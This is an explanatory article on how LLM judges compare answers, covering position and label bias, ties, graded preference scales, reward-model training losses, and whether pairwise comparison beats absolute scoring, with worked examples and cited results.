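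The study can't show whether a tie option helps. One benchmark allowed ties and the other didn't, but the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about which one allowed them. The benchmarks also used different tasks and opponents.

### Why close pairs cause most of the reversals

A judge might, for example, give a one-point bonus to whichever answer comes first. If answer A is better by two points, it wins by three when it comes first and by one when it comes second. If A is better by only half a point, it wins by 1.5 when first and loses by 0.5 when second. Swapping the order reverses the verdict whenever the bonus is larger than the difference in quality, so even a strongly biased judge can be consistent when one answer is much better.

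Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of questions when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1. GPT-4 was also more consistent on mathematics and coding questions (86%) than on writing (42%) or the humanities (36%). It often accepted wrong mathematics solutions in the same study, so its high consistency there isn't evidence of accuracy.

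Shi and colleagues found the same pattern for every judge they examined, but part of it follows from how they measure quality. They calculate a model's win rate against the fixed opponent, counting each tie or reversal as half a win, and define the quality gap as the win rate's distance from 50%. Suppose a model wins 60 of 100 comparisons consistently and loses 10, with 10 declared ties and 20 reversals. Its win rate is (60 + 15)/100 = 75%, and the gap is 25 points. Every reversal pulls the win rate towards 50%, so a large gap is possible only if the judge is fairly consistent. A judge that reversed itself on every pair would give every model a win rate of 50%.

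Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoid this circularity by using human ratings to measure the gap. Their six judges compared 200 school texts for ease of reading and 200 student essays for quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but only 66% of the closest pairs. The other judges showed the same pattern on both sets.

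The quality gap is the most important property of the answers, but the choice of judge usually matters more. When Shi and colleagues built a statistical model of position consistency from both benchmarks, removing the judge's identity worsened the fit most. Removing the quality gap had the second-largest effect, much larger than removing the task or the model that wrote the answer. Answer length had almost no effect. The gap mattered slightly more than the judge only for consistency on MT-Bench.

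A reversal rate therefore means little without knowing how close the pairs were. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates from 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama3-8B on one set of 1,120 pairs. Those two rates can be compared fairly because both models judged the same pairs, but a rate from a different set could be lower just because its pairs were easier.

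Brocai and Becker argue that overall bias figures are a poor guide for choosing a judge. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was consistent on only 22% of the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Most of Gemma's reversals involved texts of similar difficulty, where a mistake hardly changes the ranking. Across the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the most unequal pairs predicted ranking accuracy well (a correlation of 0.90), while the link with overall consistency was weaker and could have been due to chance.

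This argument is good for ranking hundreds of texts of mixed quality, but much weaker for choosing between two good answers or two leading models, because the task is then to judge close pairs. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as tasks get harder and judges improve.

### A judge can repeat itself and still be biased

Running the same prompt again doesn't detect position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show in *Reliability without Validity* that repeatability and consistency can differ widely. They tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and measured both properties for 17 of them. On MT-Bench, the correct verdict is a matter of human preference, while on JudgeBench one answer is objectively correct. The second column gives agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

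| Judge | Agreement with itself | Reversals on MT-Bench | Reversals on JudgeBench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |

A judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be sensitive to answer order. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were the most repeatable of any judge's, yet swapping the two answers changed more than a third of them on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable but far less sensitive to order.

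The last two columns suggest why some judges became less consistent on JudgeBench and others more so. A judge that can find the mistake will see a large gap in quality between a correct answer and a wrong one. If it can't, the two answers may seem equally plausible, and their order can then determine the choice. Consistency therefore depends on the gap the judge perceives, which may differ from the real one.

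High repeatability and strong bias can occur together because the two tests measure different things, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox. Both tests take few resources, so there is little reason to run only one. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these models might do better, or at least differently, in normal use.

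### Bias towards the label

When an answer moves from first to second place in an ordinary order swap, its label usually changes from A to B as well. A judge that seems to favor the first position may therefore be favoring the letter A.

Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt to check whether the judges favoured a position or a name. Claude-v1 had favoured the first answer on 75% of questions. With the new names, it favoured the first on 11% and the second on 29%. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results hardly changed, which suggests that its bias was about position.

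Li, Chen and colleagues separate the two effects by changing labels and positions independently. With X and Y as the labels, to avoid confusion with answers A and B, there are four ways to present a pair:

| Arrangement | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Original | X: answer A | Y: answer B |
| Swap positions only | Y: answer B | X: answer A |
| Swap labels only | Y: answer A | X: answer B |
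| Swap both (the ordinary order swap) | X: answer B | Y: answer A |

Their method, CalibraEval, corrects the judge's probabilities without human labels. It uses the judge's probability for X in three of these arrangements: s₀ in the original, s₁ after swapping positions only, and s₂ after swapping both. For an unbiased judge, s₀ = s₁, because X still refers to answer A, and s₀ + s₂ = 1, because X refers to answer A in one case and answer B in the other. If s₀ is 0.8 and s₂ is 0.4, their sum is 1.2, so the judge overrates X because of its label, its position or both.

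CalibraEval then looks for a function g that turns the observed probabilities into corrected ones. Over a whole set of pairs, it makes this sum as small as possible:

[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

The first two terms penalise violations of the two conditions. The last term rewards a clear difference between the answers, and λ sets the size of the reward. Without the last term, g could turn every probability into 0.5, which would satisfy both conditions but not show which answer is better. The method also requires g to preserve order, so if one probability starts higher than another, it can't end up lower. In the example, turning 0.8 into 0.7 and 0.4 into 0.3 would make the pair add up to 1.

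On RewardBench, CalibraEval raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 65.3% to 67.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 65.8% to 68.1%. Pride, an older and simpler method that estimates how much the judge favours each label in general and divides that preference out, reached 66.4% for ChatGPT and 66.5% for Llama-3-8B. CalibraEval had a larger effect on ChatGPT's consistency. Agreement between its verdicts in different arrangements rose from 0.20 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4o, which was already fairly consistent, agreement rose only from 0.826 to 0.833.

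These gains in accuracy are modest because removing a bias doesn't make the judge any better at telling which answer is better on its merits. CalibraEval needs token probabilities, and it applies one correction to every pair in a set. Li, Chen and colleagues fitted that correction to the same questions they tested it on, though without using the correct verdicts. Position bias can change direction from task to task, so a correction fitted to summaries may not work for software designs.

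### What a tie means

Ranking systems often treat a declared tie as meaning that the two answers are equal. Chatbot Arena, for example, raises a model's rating when it wins and lowers it when it loses. After a draw, it moves the two models' ratings closer together, as if the draw were evidence that the models are equally good.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. They went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still predicted every result, including draws. Accuracy improved by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. With Elo, the chess rating system, it rose from 43.9% to 45.0% on the dataset of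 search questions. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from ignoring draws.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity to find out what draws reflect. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They were hardly related to how close the two models' ratings were, and were less common only among the most unequal pairs, by 4% to 11%.

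This is consistent with the finding that position bias is strongest when answers are close in quality, because a rating is an average over many questions, and two very unequal models can give equally good answers to an easy one. If both correctly name the capital of France, a tie is the right verdict on the answers but is almost no evidence about which model is better. A reader can therefore more or less trust a declared tie when only choosing between two answers, but should be more careful when comparing models.

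The improvement in prediction is small, and an LLM rather than people rated the questions. The analysis also puts all draws in one category, whether both answers were good or both were bad.

A tie can also come from an order swap, when the judge picks A in one order and B in the other. The judge has then contradicted itself, and the answers may or may not be equal, whereas a judge that declares a tie in both orders has given the same verdict twice. Both cases add half a win to each side, so they look the same in the win rate. Keeping the original replies makes it possible to send only the contradictory cases to a person or another judge. More judges can often settle the verdict. On MT-Bench, Shi and colleagues found that at least 12 of their 15 judges agreed on more than half of the comparisons, and that fewer than 2% had no majority verdict.

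## What does a graded preference add to a direct choice?

A graded preference separates narrow wins from overwhelming ones, but somebody has to design the scale and the judge has to interpret it.

### Choosing the levels

With an odd number of levels, the middle one can mean "no difference", while an even number makes the judge pick a side. Arena-Hard and WildBench, two tests in which an LLM judge compares chat models' answers, both use five levels: much better, slightly better, tie, slightly worse and much worse. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts both among the many tests that followed MT-Bench's example.

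Projects that collect labels from people sometimes leave out the tie option. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave labellers six levels, coded from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. A separate option covered pairs in which neither answer was valid. The team wanted labellers to commit to a preference and look harder for small differences. The team then averaged several people's labels and rounded the result, which put 22% of the pairs at 0 and gave the data a seventh level that no labeller could choose. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a larger collection of more than 40,000 samples, uses the same codes.

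In *Llama 2* (2023), a paper on a family of open models from Meta, raters picked the better of two answers and marked how much better it was on a four-level scale, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest level is close to a tie, but raters who used it still picked a winner.

Words like "slightly" also need rules. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, "slightly better" is only for pairs that don't differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. If the answers are otherwise equal, the shorter one should be rated slightly better. "Much better" applies when one answer is correct and the other isn't. Because Moon answer B gets the length of the orbit wrong, a labeller who followed these rules would have to rate A as more than slightly better, and could well choose "much better". The invented judge in the earlier example called the same difference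 "A by a little". Both replies are reasonable, so preference strengths from two projects are comparable only if their guidelines match.

A graded preference can expose a position bias too mild to change the winner. Suppose positive numbers favour whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order of the answers should then reverse the sign of the judge's reply without changing its size, so a judge that replies 2 when A is first should reply −2 when A is second. If it replies −1 instead, the researcher flips the sign and averages 2 and 1 to get 1.5 in favour of A. With direct choices, the judge would have picked A both times and appeared consistent.

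### Turning levels into numbers

Five-level preferences are usually coded from −2 to 2. Suppose three judges compare two answers, and two slightly prefer A while the third strongly prefers B. The total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, a tie. If a strong preference counts as 3 instead of 2, the total is −1 and B wins. If it counts as 1.5, the total is 0.5 and A wins.

Nobody asked the judges how many slight preferences a strong one is worth, so the person who chose the numbers for the levels decided the result. People suspect scores of being arbitrary in the same way, but here the problem affects only the strength of each preference, because it is clear which answer each judge preferred. The median avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the levels. Here it is "A by a little", whatever number "a lot" gets. But the median also ignores how strongly the third judge felt, and the reason for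 asking about strength was to find that out.

The HelpSteer2 scale has no 0, so the step from −1 to 1 counts as two points, while every other step counts as one. If three people reply −1, −1 and 1, the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0, and the team excluded such pairs from training. With direct choices, the first answer would have won two votes to one.

### A model with thresholds

An ordered-response model avoids fixing the spacing between grades in advance. It assumes that the two answers differ in quality by an unobserved amount d. Each time, the judge perceives d plus random noise, and its reply depends on which thresholds the perceived difference falls between.

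If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, the chance that the perceived difference exceeds a threshold t is σ(d − t), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Suppose A is better by d = 1 and the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2:

| Reply | Perceived difference | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | Above 2 | σ(−1) | 0.27 |
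| A slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | σ(0.5) − σ(−1) | 0.35 |
| No difference | −0.5 to 0.5 | σ(1.5) − σ(0.5) | 0.20 |
| B slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | σ(3) − σ(1.5) | 0.14 |
| B much better | Below −2 | 1 − σ(3) | 0.05 |

The levels differ in width. "Slightly better" covers a range of 1.5, "no difference" covers a range of 1, and "much better" has no upper limit. With a single threshold at 0, the model becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which describes a direct choice without ties. It gives each item a strength and calculates the probability that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. Here, A wins with probability σ(1) = 0.73.

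Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely a set of replies pins down an unknown quantity such as d. By that measure, under the threshold model with these thresholds known, one five-level reply gives about as much information about d as 1.3 direct choices when d = 0, 1.6 when d = 1 and 4.4 when d = 3. At d = 3, direct choices favor A about 95% of the time, so one more direct choice adds very little information, while graded replies still vary between "slightly" and "much". Grading therefore adds most when one answer is clearly better. That helps someone who needs the size of the gap, but someone who only wants to know which answer is better can already tell from direct choices.

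If the judge in the example had a position bias worth 0.5 to the first answer, it would reply "A much better" 38% of the time when A is first and 18% when A is second. A judge who often replies "much better" may see large differences or just have low thresholds, and the model doesn't show which. Someone who combines several judges may need to estimate separate thresholds for each judge.

### Scores and preferences from the same people

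HelpSteer2-Preference is useful for comparing forms of judgement because its labellers gave both scores and preferences. Three to five people judged each pair of answers. They rated both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities, then gave a graded preference with a written reason. They saw both answers together, so their ratings are closer to joint scores than to separate ones.

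The graded preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, but the same people gave both, one straight after the other, which makes the agreement less impressive. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, the labellers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. A direct choice would probably have shown most of these preferences too, so this is evidence for comparing answers rather than for grading the comparison.

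People found it hard to agree on both which answer was better and by how much. The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raw labels scored 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, and removing the 10% of pairs where those three still differed by more than two points, raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the pairs that averaged 0 raised it to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness scores. Much of that rise was inevitable because the team removed disagreements before measuring agreement again, so the raw figure is a better guide to how reliable a single graded label is.

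The filtering still helped training. When the team kept the pairs with wide disagreement, their best model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.7% to 92.7%, and using every label instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3%.

### Does strength help a reward model?

These accuracies belong to reward models. A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. It reads one answer at a time and gives it a number, called a reward, which developers can use to train a chatbot. It usually learns from pairs in which people chose one answer and rejected the other. If Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chosen answer a probability of σ(Δ) of winning. Training reduces the loss, a penalty for poor predictions:

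plain loss = −log σ(Δ)

This uses only the direction of the preference. Two simple changes bring in its strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3 in HelpSteer2:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(Δ)

The margin loss asks for a bigger gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once. For a pair that people labelled "much better" (m = 3), the losses are:

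| Predicted gap Δ | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the model has ranked the answers correctly, but the margin loss still penalises it heavily because the gap is too small. The scaled loss gives its largest penalties only to serious mistakes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to be less affected by labelling errors, since people are more likely to get a slight preference wrong than a strong one.

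They trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B with each loss and tested them on RewardBench. Some versions learned only from preferences, and others started from a reward model already trained on the helpfulness scores. That scores-only model was 93.0% accurate.

| Loss | Preferences only | Scores, then preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (direction only) | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

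Using preference strength improved the RewardBench score by about one point with the scaled loss and by at most 0.3 points with the margin loss. The labels were the same, so most of the benefit depended on how the loss used them. The one-point gain is a little uncertain because the team tried three learning rates for each model and reported the saved version that did best on RewardBench itself. With preferences only, scaling raised accuracy on difficult chat questions from 80.3% to 83.5% but lowered it on mathematics and coding from 97.9% to 96.0%.

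The scores-only model did slightly better than any model trained only on preferences, so these results don't show that preferences are better training data than scores. But the two seem to complement each other. When the team replaced the graded preferences with differences between the helpfulness scores, the combined model reached 92.9%, no better than the scores-only model.

The team also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot itself on the pairs and needs no separate reward model. Preference strength made no clear difference to the results. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the chatbot to a reference model, the plain version won 40.4% of comparisons and the scaled version 41.0%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, they won 52.8% and 52.9%. The paper presents the scaled version as the best of the three, but these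 gaps are too small to support that. How the preferences were obtained mattered far more. When the team derived each pair's winner from the helpfulness scores instead of asking for it directly, the plain version won only 32.6% on AlpacaEval and 47.7% on Arena-Hard.

### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

The margin loss comes from *Llama 2*, which reported that it improved the helpfulness reward model, mainly on pairs with clearly different answers. The results also show that the strength labels carry information. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the final reward model agreed with people on 80.7% of pairs labelled "significantly better", 67.5% of those labelled "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better / unsure". For the weakest label, the model did little better than chance, presumably in part because the people were close to guessing too.

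A year later, Meta removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling". This is plausible under the threshold model, because a much better answer wins more often than a slightly better one, so enough direct choices also reveal the size of the gap. A reward model trained on many similar pairs can learn from those frequencies, and strength labels then add less.

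Llama 3's developers filtered out pairs with similar responses before training. *Llama 2* uses "similar" to describe pairs with weak preference labels, so the developers probably still used preference strength to decide which Llama 3 pairs to keep. This requires only a cutoff, not a number for how much stronger "significantly" is than "slightly".

Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce graded preferences to chosen and rejected. Some teams have improved their models by using preference strength, but no method for doing so has become standard.

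### Learning the thresholds

The margin and scaled losses both rely on the hand-picked values 1, 2 and 3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordered-response model instead. The reward gap replaces d, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the rewards. Six thresholds separate the seven levels of HelpSteer2. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the level in the data.

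If the model puts every training pair in the right interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds keeps every pair in place but makes the noise relatively smaller, which lowers the loss. The rewards and thresholds could therefore grow without limit. To prevent this, Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large thresholds and tune the penalty's weight for each model and dataset. The spacing no longer comes from a person's guess, but it depends on the penalty as well as on the labellers' judgements.

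They trained three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. These are the average RewardBench accuracies over the six combinations:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 78.5% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% |
| Margin loss | 75.4% |
| Learned thresholds, asymmetric | 75.1% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% |

Soft labels give each preference strength a fixed probability that the preference is right, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. In the symmetric version, the thresholds for the two answers mirror each other, like −2 and 2, as they should if swapping the answers reverses the reply. The asymmetric version could learn a position bias from the data, but this freedom seems to have hurt more than it helped.

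The symmetric version had the best average but came first in only three of the six combinations on RewardBench and four of six on a second test, RM-Bench. With Mistral on HelpSteer2, the scaled loss beat it by 80.0% to 77.9%. The main results also leave out the plain loss, so they compare ways of using preference strength but don't show whether using it is better than ignoring it.

A separate analysis does include the plain loss, for Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2. The plain model ranked 433 of the 2,985 RewardBench pairs wrongly, and the symmetric model 282. That is a large improvement, but the symmetric model's error rate here is about 9%, while the main results give an average of 16% for the same combination. Different weighting of the test's categories doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

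Among the wrongly ranked pairs, the average reward gap fell from 3.8 to 0.5, and Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the remaining mistakes are less severe. But some or all of the drop could reflect a smaller reward scale, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps the rewards small, while the plain loss has no such limit. A fair comparison would divide each model's gaps by the typical size of its rewards.

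The stronger evidence is that the model learned to predict how strong a preference is. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives 55% and 85% for validation data.) Across HelpSteer2 as a whole, always guessing "no difference" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The best of the other methods, with thresholds added after training, scored 16.1% and 48.7%, so a reward model that ranks answers well may still be poor at judging how far apart they are.

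The team also deliberately moved every training label by one level. Average accuracy was then between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. This suggests that the exact level matters little if the aim is only to rank answers, so differences in how labellers use "slightly" may be less of a worry.

The strength of a preference doesn't show whether both answers are good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses this by predicting how likely each answer is to get each rating on an ordered scale, with extra labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for some of the training data. Adding these labels changed average accuracy over four tests by −0.3 to 0.7 points, depending on model size. The labels would mainly help in setting a pass mark.

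### A big difference or an easy question?

In the threshold model, doubling d has the same effect on the replies as halving the noise and the thresholds. A judge might therefore reply "much better" because the gap is large or because the question makes even a modest gap easy to see. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, try to allow for this by learning a noise scale q for each prompt. They use DPO, so here they calculate the gap Δ from the chatbot's own probabilities for the two answers. One version replaces Δ − m with (Δ − m)/q. This keeps the target gap the same on every prompt, but the loss changes more gradually around it on noisy prompts. Another version uses Δ/q − m, which requires a larger gap on noisy prompts.

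Two sizes of Llama were trained on HelpSteer3, and each was compared with a plain DPO version on 800 prompts. A separate reward model picked the winner for each prompt. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over plain DPO, and the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

| Training method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Noise scale, Δ/q − m | 56.9% | 53.3% |
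| Noise scale, (Δ − m)/q | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Noise scale, (Δ − m)/q, adjusted for length | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |

Fixed margins alone had no measurable effect on the small model and helped the larger one a little. The best version also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so its gains can't all be attributed to the strength labels. Without the learned noise scale, the length-adjusted 8B version won 56.6%, compared with 58.9% for SimPO, which adjusts for length but ignores strength labels. The noise scale therefore seems to matter more than the margins, although Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that it measures real uncertainty among the labellers. Estimating it also requires training five extra models.

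They also checked whether strong preferences are more reliable. For each HelpSteer3 pair, they set one person's label aside and kept the case if everyone else preferred the same answer. When the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, the remaining person preferred the same answer 96.35% of the time. When it was higher, that person agreed in all 3,929 cases.

This perfect record may be a result of data cleaning. HelpSteer2 dropped any pair whose three remaining labels differed by more than two points. On a scale with no 0, that removes every disagreement about which answer is better, except −1 against 1. If HelpSteer3 used the same filter, its data could not include anyone who preferred the other answer when someone else had a strong preference. A proper test would need the original, unfiltered labels.

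## Why might avoiding absolute scores make judgments more reliable?

Two judges can agree about which answers are better and still give very different scores if one is strict and the other lenient. If the strict judge scores one answer and the lenient judge scores the other, the worse answer may win. A direct choice avoids this mistake because one judge considers both answers. This usual argument for comparing answers instead of scoring them is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

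A simple model makes the argument exact:

score = a + b·q + e

Here q is the true quality of the answer on the stated criterion, a is the judge's offset, b is the judge's slope, and e is random noise that averages to zero. A lenient judge has a high offset. A judge with a small slope gives good and bad answers similar scores.

Suppose answer A deserves 7 and answer B deserves 8. These answers are unrelated to the Moon question. The strict judge has an offset of −1 and the lenient judge an offset of 1. Both have a slope of 1 and no noise.

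| | Score for A | Score for B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Lenient judge | 8 | 9 | 1 |

If the strict judge scores only B and the lenient judge scores only A, A wins by 8 to 7, although B is better. Either judge would choose B after seeing both. But either judge would also give B the higher score, and subtracting one judge's two scores gives

score of B − score of A = b(q_B − q_A) + (e_B − e_A)

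The offset disappears whenever the same judge scores both answers in the same way, even in separate prompts, as in the RewardBench tests described earlier. It is therefore a reason to avoid mixing judges, but not to prefer choices to scores.

The slope remains, but as long as it is positive, it changes only the margin and not the winner. A judge with a slope of 2 reports gaps twice as large as a judge with a slope of 1, and so has twice the weight when someone averages the gaps from several judges. Graded preferences have the same weakness, since judges differ in what they call "much better".

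### How large are the offsets?

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLMs mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient and the strictest judge differed by 219 points on average. Their correlations with human marks hardly differed, ranging from 0.47 to 0.56, because adding a constant to every score does not change the correlation.

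A new version of a model is effectively a new judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. Anyone who compares a score stored last year with one from today's version may be repeating the mistake in the example, even if the judge's name hasn't changed.

Researchers can correct an offset and keep the scores. In the same study, the newer version of one judge made a group of students appear to have declined by 133 points. Calibration against human-marked essays reduced the apparent decline to 0.1 points, and 30 to 100 such essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, estimates each judge's leniency together with the models' abilities. Switching judges moved a model's score by up to 0.36 on a scale where those abilities spanned roughly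 3.3 units. After the researchers subtracted the estimated leniency, the remaining bias was at most 0.06.

"Arbitrary" can also mean that a scale has no natural zero or unit. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that its quality scale can be shifted or stretched, with matching changes to the model's other numbers, without affecting any prediction. Celsius and Fahrenheit are arbitrary in the same way, and both put a week's temperatures in the same order, so errors arise only when someone mixes readings from the two.

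### What a comparison can still save

Subtracting one judge's scores for two answers leaves three sources of error that comparing the answers directly might reduce: drift in the judge's standards, rounding, and the difficulty of scoring an answer without another to compare it with.

Drift means that the judge's offset changes between scores. If a teacher's offset falls from 0 to −1.5 after marking A, then A gets 7 and B gets 6.5 instead of 8, so the worse answer wins. A judge who considers both answers together applies the same offset to both. An LLM doesn't get tired, and each call starts afresh, so its nearest equivalent to drift is probably random variation in the standard it applies. It might deduct one point for a small error in one call and three points in another. With both answers in one prompt, it can apply the same deduction to each. Averaging several separate scores for each answer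 would also reduce this variation.

Rounding hides small differences. If a judge's impressions of two answers are 7.6 and 8.4, whole-number scoring gives both an 8. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, isolate this problem in a model with no noise. All raters agree on the true order of the items, and each gives a thumbs-up to every item above a personal threshold. If two items have true scores of 0.60 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, only a rater whose threshold lies between those scores will rate them differently. When thresholds are spread evenly, that is 2% of raters, so it takes 50 raters on average to separate the items. Any one of those raters could have ordered the two items correctly by comparing them directly.

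For an almost perfect ranking of n items, the number of raters needed grows as n², while the number of comparisons needed grows only as n log n. Ten times as many items would need a hundred times as many raters. Using a scale with k levels divides the number of raters needed by k − 1. A rough ranking, with items a few places out on average, needs far fewer raters.

These results depend on having many raters with different thresholds. A single judge with fixed thresholds and no noise would give the two items the same score every time. With a little noise, the judge will sometimes score an impression of 8.4 as a 9 and one of 7.6 as a 7, so the averages separate. The probability-weighted scores described earlier use this variation, so they can break ties between whole-number scores.

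The last problem is that the judge must place an answer on a scale with no other answer in view. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, model a rating as a comparison between the item and a hidden threshold, which they estimate from the data. On this account, scoring is also a comparison, but the judge has to supply the threshold from memory. In their example of climate videos, rating a denialist's talk as harmful and an expert's as reliable takes little effort, but deciding which of two good explanations to recommend takes more thought and may be more informative.

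There is some evidence that this matters for LLM judges. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two LLMs judged six possible replies in each of 300 situations. Their verdicts on how the six replies compared had a correlation of 0.36 when they scored each reply separately and 0.71 when they compared each one with a reference reply. A constant offset can't explain the improvement, because it has no effect on a correlation. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many judgments, k, are needed to raise a reliability of r to a target R:

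k = R(1 − r) / [r(1 − R)]

By this calculation, reaching a target of 0.8 takes about 7 separate scores per reply but only 1.6 comparisons. The comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings more often, 73% of the time against 63–69% for the scores. This matters because two judges can agree with each other only because they share a bias.

A judge that sees a second answer may not make good use of it. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) tested a small, 2-billion-parameter model on five benchmarks. Scoring options separately remained competitive, though showing them together helped on some tasks. In controlled experiments, the model often failed to compare options effectively, even after training on how they related to one another. Comparing answers also introduces position bias, so total error can rise even if drift and rounding disappear.

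### Thurstone's law

A comparison can remove shared errors, but it can't remove errors that affect only one answer. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gave a formula that keeps the two apart. A person who looks at the same handwriting sample several times won't always form the same impression of it. Thurstone defined his scale so that one person's impressions of a sample form a bell curve on it, around a typical value S. He called the spread of that curve, σ, the discriminal dispersion. When the judge compares two samples, the one that makes the better impression at that moment wins. The law is

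S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The number x₁₂ is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the share of comparisons that sample 1 wins. A share of 50% gives 0, and 76% gives about 0.71. The correlation r measures how strongly the errors in the two impressions rise and fall together.

Thurstone's example of a positive r is a judge in a generous mood, who sees slightly more merit than usual in both samples, so the effect cancels out when the judge compares them. Contrast can make r negative, because when one sample looks unusually fine, the other may look worse beside it. The table shows how often the better of two answers wins if both have the same spread and their typical values are one spread apart.

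| Correlation r | Better answer wins |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 72% |
| 0 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 94% |

A shared mood therefore makes comparisons much more reliable, while contrast makes them slightly less reliable. But Thurstone thought it safe to assume a correlation of zero for complex material such as handwriting and children's drawings. If this also holds for model answers, and the spread is the same whether the judge sees one answer or two, then a direct choice has no advantage over subtracting two unrounded scores, because it gives the same winner without the margin. Any benefit would have to come from judges forming steadier impressions when they see both answers.

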